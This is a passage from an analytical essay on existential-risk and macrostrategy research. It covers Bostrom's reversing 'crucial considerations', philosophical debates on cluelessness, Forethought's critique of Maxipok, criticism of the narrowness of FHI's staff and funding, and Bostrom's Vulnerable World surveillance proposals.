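Researchers can investigate some of these steps. Historians could check whether safety research on nuclear power or genetic engineering began only after large projects did. The claim that somebody will build nanotechnology anyway is harder to check, since it depends on a conjecture that observation cannot refute. The first five steps are real reversals, but the last is advice about tactics. It concerns what a small group should campaign for, and a person can accept it while still hoping that nanotechnology comes slowly. Bostrom did so,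 since his slides list nanotechnology among the things he would tentatively like less of.

Five is still a lot, and Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that he had reached the end. Partly as a joke, he also gave a series of arguments for and against voting. At one step, the voter decides that thinking so hard about the question proves they are unusually wise, so they should vote. At the next, they decide that such a wise person's time is too valuable to spend at a polling station. After ten steps, Bostrom said, "we ran out of steam". If people stop only when they are tired, someone who wants money for nanotechnology can stop at a step that supports funding it.

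Bostrom suggested several reasons why such ladders arise. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and have seen what works, and evolution has probably fitted their wishes to what they can achieve. A utilitarian who cares about billions of years of future civilisation has no such experience. The goal itself may be hard to understand, because nobody is sure how to compare amounts of happiness in an infinite universe. Humanity may also be near a turning point such as superintelligence, close enough to see roughly what it involves but too far away to know what to do about it. Thinkers may also have only recently acquired the concepts they need to explore these questions.

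If the new concepts are causing the reversals, the reversals should become rarer as people finish working through those concepts. If the cause is a lack of feedback, the reversals could continue for as long as nobody can see the results of following the advice.

### A simple model

A model can show how quickly reversals would erode confidence. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that *n* important considerations remain undiscovered, and that each has the same probability *q* of reversing the advice, independently of the others. Today's advice will turn out to be right if the number of reversals is even, because every second reversal restores it. The probability of this is

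(1 + (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ) ÷ 2.

If *q* is 0.3, the chance that today's advice still stands is 70 per cent after one new consideration, 58 per cent after two and about 50.5 per cent after five, which is hardly better than a coin toss. In most of the cases where it still stands after five, the advice has been reversed and then restored, since the chance that none of the five reverses it is only 17 per cent.

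If following good advice gains as much as following bad advice loses, the expected gain from following today's advice is (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ of what it seems to be, or about 1 per cent in the example with five considerations. A defender could reply that 1 per cent of an astronomical benefit is still astronomical, but this assumes that *q* is below one half. If *q* were 0.7, the probability that today's advice is still right after five considerations would be 49.5 per cent, and doing the opposite would be slightly better. Someone who cannot say whether *q* is above or below one half therefore does not know whether to follow the advice or reverse it.

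The assumptions are doubtful, especially independence. In the nanotechnology ladder, the claim that somebody will build nanotechnology anyway and the argument about the best order both depend on the completion conjecture, so both fail if the conjecture is false.

The model also assumes that every consideration is weighty enough to overturn all the earlier ones. A real consideration might only strengthen or weaken the case for an action. Suppose that the known reasons favour an action by 10 units, and that each undiscovered one is equally likely to add or subtract 1. Five of them could not reverse the advice. A hundred would have about a 14 per cent chance of reversing it, and 10,000 would have about a 46 per cent chance. The chance of reversal therefore depends on how many considerations are missing and how large they are compared with the known ones. If people tend to notice the largest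 considerations first, the advice will become more stable over time, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers say people are clueless about an action when they have no good reason to think its total long-run effects would be better or worse than those of the alternative. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind of cluelessness from a troubling one.

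Her example of the harmless kind, simple cluelessness, is helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people and everyone they meet afterwards. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child they conceive. That child's life, and the lives of any descendants, are among the effects of the good deed. These effects do not die away, and they probably do not cancel out. In a long series of random steps forwards and backwards, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. The probability that helping the old lady has better total consequences than ignoring her is therefore only about one half.

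Greaves thinks this should not trouble anyone deciding what to do. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which ignoring her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not, so the choice depends on the benefit to the old lady.

This reasoning uses a form of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not red, but could also give it one tenth, because the book might be any of ten colours. Greaves accepts this but thinks some restricted version must be right, since nearly everyone relies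 on one in reasoning about a coin toss or a medical trial.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one action to be substantially better than those of another, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Preventing children's deaths affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. The nanotechnology ladder also involves opposing reasons with no clear way to weigh them.

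Greaves doubts that the problem is as deep as it feels. People face equally messy reasons when they choose a career, decide whether to have children or consider giving up caffeine, and most manage without despair. She suggests that either it is also a mistake to worry too much about charity, or her three conditions do not fully explain the worry.

### From imprecise probabilities to indecision

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) takes the problem further. It assumes that when evidence is very poor, a rational person should have a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10 to 60 per cent, rather than a single one. These are called imprecise probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such models as having a long history. Mogensen combines them with the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some alternative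 has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.

He compares the malaria charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The malaria charity looks clearly better if long-run effects are ignored. But on Bostrom's smaller estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, raising the probability of extinction by one in 10¹⁵ loses ten lives in expectation, which is more than the donation saves. If a donor's set of probabilities includes some on which bednets raise the risk by that much, perhaps through their effects on population and technology, the donor may give to either charity under the maximality rule.

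Mogensen does not recommend Make-A-Wish. He suspects that projects aimed directly at the far future would fare no better, because nobody has good evidence that they work. This is awkward for macrostrategy because the enormous numbers that seemed to give existential risk priority over everything else also make every comparison depend on tiny changes in probability that nobody can estimate.

The argument has two weak points, which Mogensen acknowledges. He cannot prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and relies on the intuition that they should be. The maximality rule also has the odd consequence of letting someone turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule allows someone whose probabilities for rain range from 10 to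 90 per cent to refuse each of them. Mogensen thinks the rival rules also have problems. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions of effective altruists but does not know how to defend them.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni bases a stronger argument on unawareness. A gambler who rolls a die is uncertain about the result but can list every possibility. Someone in 1800 who wanted to prevent future wars could not give nuclear war any probability, because nobody had conceived of it. People can also be aware of a possibility only in outline. "Misaligned AIs take over" covers a vast number of different futures, some of them much worse than others. In a summary of his case, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises, which run roughly as follows:

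1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone affected, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds. The actions are then incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good either.
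3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is too coarse in this way.

It follows that impartial concern for everyone gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni thinks people can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. An earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025), develops a version of expected value that allows for unawareness by giving an interval instead of a single number. If one action is better than another on some reasonable ways of filling in the missing details and worse on others, he thinks people should suspend judgement.

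Defenders of ordinary expected value often reply that if nobody knows whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall, they cancel out on average. This reply works in the case of the old lady, but DiGiovanni is right that it does not work in general. Not knowing which of two heaps is heavier is no reason to think they weigh exactly the same. He adds that when people discover a new possibility, they should change their beliefs about the ones still undiscovered, which would upset any balance.

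Others object that the argument proves too much. Halstead, in an online discussion called *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), pointed out that similar reasoning would apply to decisions about his own interests, yet he would not wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. DiGiovanni answers that people understand roads and have long crossed them successfully, but have neither advantage when judging an action's effects on the whole cosmos. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) replies that it is unclear where a problem becomes too poorly understood for a best guess. The two extremes still differ, but the unclear boundary matters because macrostrategists' projects lie at many points between them. Reducing accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, for example, is much closer to crossing a road than steering the settlement of other galaxies is.

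The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell rejects the conclusion in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). He says people can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad overall, and should be more confident of this than of DiGiovanni's three premises together. He also thinks there may be a correct probability even if nobody can describe how to find it. A commenter answered by imagining an "Anti-Richard" who expects nuclear war to be good in the long run, perhaps because the survivors would be more careful. People who misjudge cliffs die, which gives some reason to think those still alive judge them well, but nothing similar has selected people for good judgement about the next billion years.

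Chappell also borrows an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two sealed bags each contain a holiday ticket, one for the mountains and one for the sea. A person finds the holidays so different that neither seems better, even with $20 added to one of them. If someone slips $20 into one of the bags, the person should still choose that bag, despite knowing that this preference will vanish when the bags are open. Chappell argues that saving a life is likewise a reason to act, even if full knowledge would make the overall comparison impossible. The example is persuasive because the sealed bags are identical apart from the money, so it supports saving lives in cases of simple cluelessness. In complex cases the unknown effects of the two actions are not alike, and Chappell admits that the matter is then less straightforward and comes down to judgement.

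His last proposal is that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. This is a sensible starting point for health or peace, but macrostrategists disagree most about things such as economic growth and faster computers, where people looked for hidden harms because the benefits were visible.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (2026) disputes DiGiovanni's first premise, arguing that people should start with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of trying to compare the welfare of the whole universe. DiGiovanni points out that the choice of which premise to give up matters in practice. Someone who sets aside the effects they cannot weigh will probably favour causes with near-term benefits, while someone who trusts best guesses about everything should take account of as many strange considerations as possible.

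If nobody can compare actions by their total consequences, critics of macrostrategy also cannot say that closing FHI was better for the world than expanding it. The more limited conclusion that advice is weaker when it depends on effects nobody has observed is harder to rebut, and it does count against much of macrostrategy.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom proposed several remedies, though he said he had no crisp answer. He advised against acting hastily, especially in ways that people cannot undo. This makes sense for anyone who expects more reversals, because it limits the harm from a mistake. But waiting can also be irrevocable. If irresponsible people are about to finish a dangerous technology, those who wait may lose their only chance to finish it first.

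He recommended more analysis, and also changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require, since another may soon follow. The reversal model gives a rough idea of how much less. A person who expects two more considerations, each with a 30 per cent chance of reversing the advice, should count the gain from following the new argument at only 16 per cent of its apparent size.

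He also suggested giving weight to other moral views. In his "parliamentary model", a person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and then does whatever the delegates would agree on. If utilitarians had 60 per cent of the seats, they could probably win support for research into future risks, but the other delegates would demand a great deal in return for accepting a serious breach of people's rights. Similarly, someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might give more weight to selfish aims while the conclusions of the altruistic arguments keep changing. He advised people more generally to focus more on near-term and convenient aims. Following this advice makes a person's behaviour steadier, but it doesn't show what would be best for the distant future.

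Finally, Bostrom wanted civilisation to become better at deliberating, and to use its powers more wisely instead of just acquiring more. This would help with many problems, though he admitted that a further consideration could show it to be a mistake.

He also looked for a simpler goal, by analogy with chess. A chess program cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and then scores the position by features such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. Bostrom proposed scoring actions morally by a rule he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. But chess masters learned what makes a good position by finishing thousands of games, and macrostrategists have no such experience.

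### Replacing the rule about existential risk

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published an attack on Maxipok, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). It accepts that the far future matters enormously, and argues that people can improve the future in ways that have little to do with avoiding catastrophe. The argument divides the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the total gain is

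(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

Followers of Maxipok consider only the reduction in existential risk. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian rule. If the future is worth 100 without such a government, the lower risk adds 1 and the damage to the future subtracts 5. Following Maxipok would therefore mean creating the government and leaving the world worse off by 4.

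The numbers are invented, and if the risk from terrorism were 6 per cent instead of 1, creating the government would be the better choice. But the example still refutes the rule as a general guide. It is also relevant to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which Bostrom discussed stronger global governance as protection against such weapons.

Maxipok would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some single very high value, because people could then do little except change which group the future falls into. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy and examines several defences of it. One is that any decent civilisation may gradually become nearly ideal, but a dictator who could rule for ever might learn what is good and not care. Another is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most flourishing futures come close to it.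 But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be, so bad futures could still vary enormously in value.

Alternatively, the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than the rest, which would make all other uses nearly worthless. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The paper concedes that "from the armchair, it seems extremely hard to be confident in anything specific". Even if the claim is true, different groups might divide up the galaxy and use their parts well or badly, so the future could fall anywhere between nearly worthless and the best possible.

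A defender of Maxipok could also say that the effects of everything except extinction will eventually fade. The paper replies that this would support a narrower rule, to keep some civilisation of human origin going. Someone who followed that rule would no longer give priority to AI alignment, since AIs that killed everyone would be such a civilisation. The paper also argues that AI could enforce laws or values indefinitely, and judges such "lock-in" at least as likely this century as extinction. Its new advice is to prevent bad lock-ins and improve any that happen, though it still treats reducing existential risk as important.

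Part of the paper, though not all of it, is an armchair argument correcting itself. That part shows that Maxipok needs an assumption such as Dichotomy, and the correction will last because no future discovery about AI or space could make the rule sound without one. Bostrom had already qualified the rule in 2014, when he called it "at best, a rule of thumb" and mentioned less than drastic changes to humanity's course as one of the cases it might miss.

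The new priority is much less secure. No observation led to it, and the estimate that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction is a judgement, like Ord's one in six. The paper describes itself as a step in an evolution from fear of nuclear winter to extinction in general, then to existential risk and now to lock-in. Much of the practical advice hasn't changed, such as to slow progress towards advanced AI and increase international cooperation. But in 2014 Bostrom's best guess was that the leading AI project should be many years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down and add safety measures without being overtaken. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends spreading power over advanced AI so that no single company or country predominates. A government deciding whether to back one national AI project or several would find these recommendations hard to reconcile, and nobody has evidence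 of how either arrangement would turn out.

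## Who does the reasoning

There is little evidence on whether one leading AI project would be better than several, so researchers' recommendations depend mostly on their assumptions. It therefore matters who the researchers are, because a group whose members believe similar things will make the same mistakes and have trouble noticing them, even if all of them are clever and honest.

A formula from statistics shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose that *n* equally skilled people estimate some quantity, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

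*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

people whose errors are unrelated. At a correlation of 0.1, forty people are worth about eight independent ones. At 0.5 they are worth about two, and recruiting another thousand of the same kind would not raise the figure above two. FHI had around forty staff at its largest, though nobody has measured how closely their errors matched.

### Four kinds of narrowness

A group can be narrow in its disciplines, moral outlook, social background or funding, and each kind of narrowness could lead to different mistakes. Cremer and Kemp offer evidence of all four.

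| Narrowness | Evidence | A mistake it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels | Missing methods that other fields use to assess risk |
| Moral outlook | In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, and fewer still would be total utilitarians | Thinking a technology is unstoppable because one hopes for its benefits |
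| Social background | Of 760 transhumanists surveyed in 2007, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties | Overlooking dangers that mostly affect other people |
| Funding | Billionaires and millionaires supply a disproportionate share of the money | Avoiding conclusions that donors would dislike |

Neither survey sampled people who study existential risk. The first asked philosophers in general about consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. About 26 per cent favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and 18 per cent favoured virtue ethics, so no view had a majority and consequentialism was not a fringe position. The second survey covered members of the World Transhumanist Association, but someone can work on preventing pandemics without wanting to become posthuman.

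The field's writings are better evidence. Cremer and Kemp find elements of the techno-utopian approach in nearly all the well-known books, though they call it an ideal type that no single author has to fit exactly. By May 2021, Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk together had 1,046 citations, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect, and the older papers had had much longer to collect citations.

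They also say that an unrepresentative outlook may still be correct, but suggest that it can distort judgements of fact. They observe that people in the field are often willing to stop dangerous biological research but rarely propose stopping AI, and suspect that this is because AI is central to the techno-utopian future and more dangerous viruses are not. They cite weather modification as evidence that governments can restrain a technology. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed research. But AI is much more profitable than artificial rain, so the treaty is weak evidence that a ban on AI would work. Their suspicion fits *The Precipice*, which recommends research on making AI safe, better than it fits the whole field. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want an international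 halt to the development of superintelligence.

The evidence on funding is also mixed. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had granted over $14 million to FHI and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. But Sandberg reports that from 2005 to 2016 FHI got 60 per cent of its money from Oxford's Martin School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Open Philanthropy made its two major grants in 2017 and 2018, after Bostrom had published the completion conjecture, his main papers on existential risk and *Superintelligence*. Its money did not produce those ideas, though it may have determined which of them people could build a career on. But FHI's first donor, James Martin, already believed that this was a "make or break century". Academic grants also distorted the work, because researchers sometimes had to take on less relevant projects for the money.

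### What a list of hazards leaves out

Cremer and Kemp's best example of what existential risk researchers miss comes from other disciplines. Researchers who study disasters and climate change often divide risk into four parts. For a flood, the hazard is the rising river, exposure is the people and buildings in its path, and vulnerability is how easily the water harms them. Response is what people do about the flood, which can also make things worse. Cremer and Kemp say that most texts on existential risk focus on a few hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and asteroids, and on whether each could kill everyone.

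Research on volcanoes shows the difference between the two approaches. In *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2024) write that research on global volcanic catastrophes has concentrated on eruptions rated 7 or 8 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, where each step up means roughly ten times as much erupted material. An eruption rated 4 would hardly belong on a list of hazards, because it is far too small to cool the planet and ruin the world's harvests.

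When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, the wind carried its ash towards Europe, governments closed the airspace, and the world economy lost $5 billion. Mani and colleagues call this the costliest eruption on record. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, rated 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, was a hundred times larger but cost only about $374 million. The difference came from exposure (Iceland is upwind of some of the world's busiest air routes), vulnerability (ash damages jet engines) and the response, since most of the loss came from grounding aircraft. Pinatubo was much worse in human terms, however, because it killed hundreds of people.

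Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points" where moderate eruptions could disrupt critical infrastructure. One is northern Taiwan, where ash could cut off power and transport for TSMC, the company that makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced computer chips. Another is the Luzon Strait, a narrow sea passage with many communication cables. In 2006 an earthquake set off underwater landslides there that broke nine cables, and eleven ships needed 49 days to repair them. The largest loss they cite comes from a model in which an eruption rated 6 at Mount Rainier, near Seattle, could cost the world up to $7.63 trillion over five years.

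A macrostrategist can accept all of this without changing any conclusion about extinction. Even $7.63 trillion is less than 2 per cent of what the world produces in five years, whereas Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Cremer and Kemp would answer that disasters interact. For example, holding down global temperatures by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere may look safe enough by itself. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would soon return, in a world already in ruins.

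The disagreement depends on how likely a moderate eruption is to lead to an existential catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Ord puts the existential risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 per century. If 20 moderate eruptions hit pinch points each century, each would have to raise the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 200,000 for them to add as much risk. Researchers can map the cables and factories near a volcano, but the steps from a chip shortage to the end of civilisation are as speculative as any scenario about AI. Ord also partly accounts for indirect effects by discussing "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one.

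The four-part approach may not change which extinction risks come first, but it is better for finding ways to protect people. For example, nobody can prevent an eruption, but a company can prepare for one by making its chips in two places.

The correction also came from within the field. Mani works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which quotes her as saying that scenarios with colossal eruptions are valid but that smaller eruptions hitting critical systems are "more probable". Her correction shows what a wider range of disciplines can add, and is also evidence that the field already had some of that range.

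### How FHI chose its staff

Sandberg describes FHI as a mixture of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, and says this mix of backgrounds and disciplines proved valuable. Its scholarships supported doctoral students in subjects as far apart as law and zoology. But Oxford's administrative structure made it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. The university also insisted on conventional academic careers, which in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. FHI's own history therefore supports part of the complaint about philosophers at the top, though it also suggests that the university was responsible for much of the problem.

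FHI's hiring policy is harder to judge. The institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them, so it could risk hiring unusual candidates. It also gave little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance or staying within one's own subject. Researchers with strange ideas and no reputation could get a hearing, which probably helped FHI take AI seriously before most academics did.

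The same policy could also have made the staff more alike. If an institute cares little about outside opinion, its members' opinions of one another count for more. For example, if half of new recruits share the prevailing outlook, and the institute renews 40 per cent of their contracts but only 20 per cent of the others', then two-thirds of those who stay will share the outlook. After a second round of renewals, four-fifths will. These rates are invented, and FHI may have valued people who disagreed. Cremer was working there when she and Kemp published their criticism.

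### A critique from the humanities

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the English professors Schuster and Woods argue that Bostrom neglects a tradition of thinking about existence. In the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they say they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. Existential philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon started from the experience of living in a particular, mortal body, which they thought differed with a person's sex and race. Bostrom, by contrast, treats mortality as one of the problems a posthuman future might solve.

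The complaint about the word "existential" is weak, since an economist can write about a depression without discussing psychiatry. A review in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective describes the use of existentialism against Bostrom as fruitful but ironic, and calls the shared word a coincidence.

Schuster and Woods have a better point about who gets hurt. They argue that reducing existential risk makes sense only if people confront actual suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism and poverty. A phrase like "the risk to humanity" obscures how much more danger some people are in than others. Disaster researchers study similar differences in exposure and vulnerability, and ignoring them can lead to factual mistakes. For example, a forecaster who assumes that everyone can leave a flooded city will underestimate the number of deaths. These differences matter less for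 extinction, which by definition kills everyone.

Schuster and Woods also think people in the field are too fond of technical remedies. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed "moral bioenhancement", altering people biologically so that they behave better. Schuster and Woods would prefer new forms of democracy. Their criticism could be a useful correction, but their approach gives no way to estimate a risk, and they admit that existential thought alone will not stop a catastrophe. Writing for CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, Schuster agrees with Bostrom that existential risks need urgent study.

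### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

When Cremer and Kemp announced their paper on the EA Forum, they described how hard it had been to publish. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Some, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the disagreements. They did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

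Several funders replied that they were not hostile to criticism. William MacAskill offered to help pay for serious criticism of longtermism and effective altruism. Another funder promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions, and a third wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These assurances may have been sincere, but a young researcher who is afraid of losing a grant will keep quiet whether or not the fear is justified. According to Cremer and Kemp, many people privately thanked them for saying what they would not dare to write. Outsiders cannot check this because those people wanted to remain anonymous.

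Other readers thought the paper itself was at fault. One of the most popular comments called it poorly argued, because it covered too many subjects and often asserted a problem without considering the obvious reply. The commenter's main example was differential technological development, the policy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The paper says it is unclear why this would be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones. One possible answer is that a ban needs the agreement of nearly every country, while a single rich donor can speed up work on vaccines.

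The authors replied that they had meant to list open questions, and that nobody asks other papers in the field to answer every possible objection. They had a point about unequal standards, since the field had adopted differential development with very little peer-reviewed research to support it. But a critic who calls something unclear should still give the best-known argument for it.

Another dispute concerned Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism who had worked on a draft. A commenter accused Cremer and Kemp of deception for not disclosing this. Cremer answered that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft and that she had joined them in December 2020. She said that she and Kemp had then parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and that the people who later opposed publication had not known of Torres's involvement. She also acknowledged that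 one consideration had been how effective altruists would react to Torres's name. Disclosure would have helped readers judge the account of the paper's reception, but it would not have affected the quality of the arguments.

It is often hard to tell whether a community has ignored a critic or has listened and disagreed. In the same discussion, two people gave different accounts of one such case, and both may have described their own experience accurately. The happiness researcher Michael Plant complained that GiveWell had largely dismissed his case for judging charities by their effect on how people feel, which he had been making since 2015. An Open Philanthropy researcher had already written there that he began investigating the subject that year and found serious problems with the studies.

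The field eventually included Cremer and Kemp's paper, which became the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024. The same volume contains the article on volcanoes.

### Whether a more varied group would do better

One reply to the whole objection is that specialisation is normal. People who care about animals run animal charities, and people who care about distant generations study threats to them. People with other moral views have far more influence over courts, schools and hospitals. On this account, people of every outlook do best if they have most influence over the things they care about most, and nobody is harmed if longtermists are over-represented in one small field. A representative sample of people alive today would still leave out future generations, whose interests longtermists are trying to protect.

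This is a good defence of research that affects nobody else, but a poor reason to let longtermists decide on worldwide surveillance, which everyone would have to live under. Specialisation also explains shared values better than it explains shared beliefs about facts. For example, all the doctors in a hospital should care about the patients, but some should also question a doubtful diagnosis.

Another reply is that showing a source is biased does not refute its argument. Bias matters when readers have to take a claim on trust, as they do with some claims in macrostrategy but not others. Anyone can check the bound on natural extinction, so it makes no difference who calculated it. But Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk from AI is partly a personal judgement, and people who accept it on trust have good reason to ask how the experts came to hold their views.

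It is less certain than Cremer and Kemp suggest that a more varied group would judge better. They rely on theoretical work and simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups of problem-solvers can outperform groups of individually better ones. The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds on this work to argue that inclusive democracies should make better decisions than a wise few. But in Hong and Page's model, everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, whereas macrostrategists usually can't. For example, a philosopher and a volcanologist who disagree about the next century may never learn which of them was right.

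Averaging does not need that condition, but it does need people's errors to fall on both sides of the truth, so that they partly cancel. Suppose the true answer is 100. Three similar people guess 80, 82 and 84, which miss by 18 on average, and their average is 82. Three very different people guess 60, 95 and 150, which miss by about 32 on average, yet their average is about 102. If the second group had guessed 40, 50 and 60, its variety would not have helped. The accuracy of the median forecast in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is evidence for averaging, but it does not show that variety helped.

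Variety helps only if people bring different assumptions, and differences in social background don't guarantee that. Two people of different sexes and nationalities who learned the subject in the same Oxford seminar may make the same mistakes. An engineer who repairs undersea cables might know something neither has considered.

Researchers in the field have made some attempts to examine their own community. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) describe an exercise in which people who study global risk imagined how their community might develop. They conclude that the community needs ways to resolve conflicts, and should think harder about what it wants to achieve and how to tell whether it is making progress. Their co-authors include Kemp and a member of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation.

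The field lost its best-known institution when FHI closed the following year. Sandberg says FHI had helped to start new organisations, many of which have different goals or methods. Researchers are willing to attack old doctrines, as Forethought did in January 2026 when it rejected Bostrom's rule of giving priority to existential risk. But Forethought still assumed that the far future matters enormously, the moral assumption that outsiders are most likely to question.

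## Recommendations and the institutions that would carry them out

A moral assumption that most people reject does them little harm while it stays in a research paper, but it matters more when researchers use it to advise governments. Critics complain that macrostrategists often give advice without naming anyone who could act on it, and that they expect institutions to do what their designers intended, although officials have their own interests. They also complain that some of the advice would change everyone's life without their consent.

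*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser 2022) criticises William MacAskill's book on longtermism for neglecting institutions and consent. MacAskill compares society today to molten glass that people can still shape, and fears that advanced AI could fix one set of values for millions of years. Schliesser replies that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of such rigidity and ignores the institutions that keep values diverse. MacAskill cites China's Hundred Schools of Thought as an example of an open-minded age. Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helps many values coexist. He adds that MacAskill and his movement have made themselves "humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent. This charge is unfair to a book, which readers can ignore, but it is a reasonable worry about advice that works only if everyone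 has to obey it.

### Policing and governing a vulnerable world

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" contains the clearest example of such advice. Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which some invention would otherwise ruin civilisation: restricting technology, changing people's motives, far more effective policing, and far stronger global governance. He thinks that stopping invention altogether is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

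He also expects little from changing people's motives. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the danger from them by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number it would take to do so is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six. That leaves policing and governance as general remedies.

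Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he says, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how people might use such a system.

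The system would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose again that 8,000 people would use an easy method of mass destruction. If each could destroy one city, a system that stopped 90 per cent of them would still let 800 through. If each could release a pathogen that kills billions, the system would have to stop all of them. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, its chance of missing any given plotter could be no higher than about one in 76,000. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which in this case would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

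National governments could build such a system, and many are already expanding their surveillance. It is much less clear who would create the global governance. Bostrom argues that the world needs it because states so often fail to cooperate. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted the risk of annihilation, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. If states could not agree to disarm further even under that threat, they will probably not agree to create an institution that can overrule them.

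Bostrom mentions another route, in which one superpower becomes strong enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. He says this would "theoretically be satisfactory" as far as his hypothesis is concerned, though people may have other reasons to want legitimate government. Everyone outside that superpower would have strong reasons to want it.

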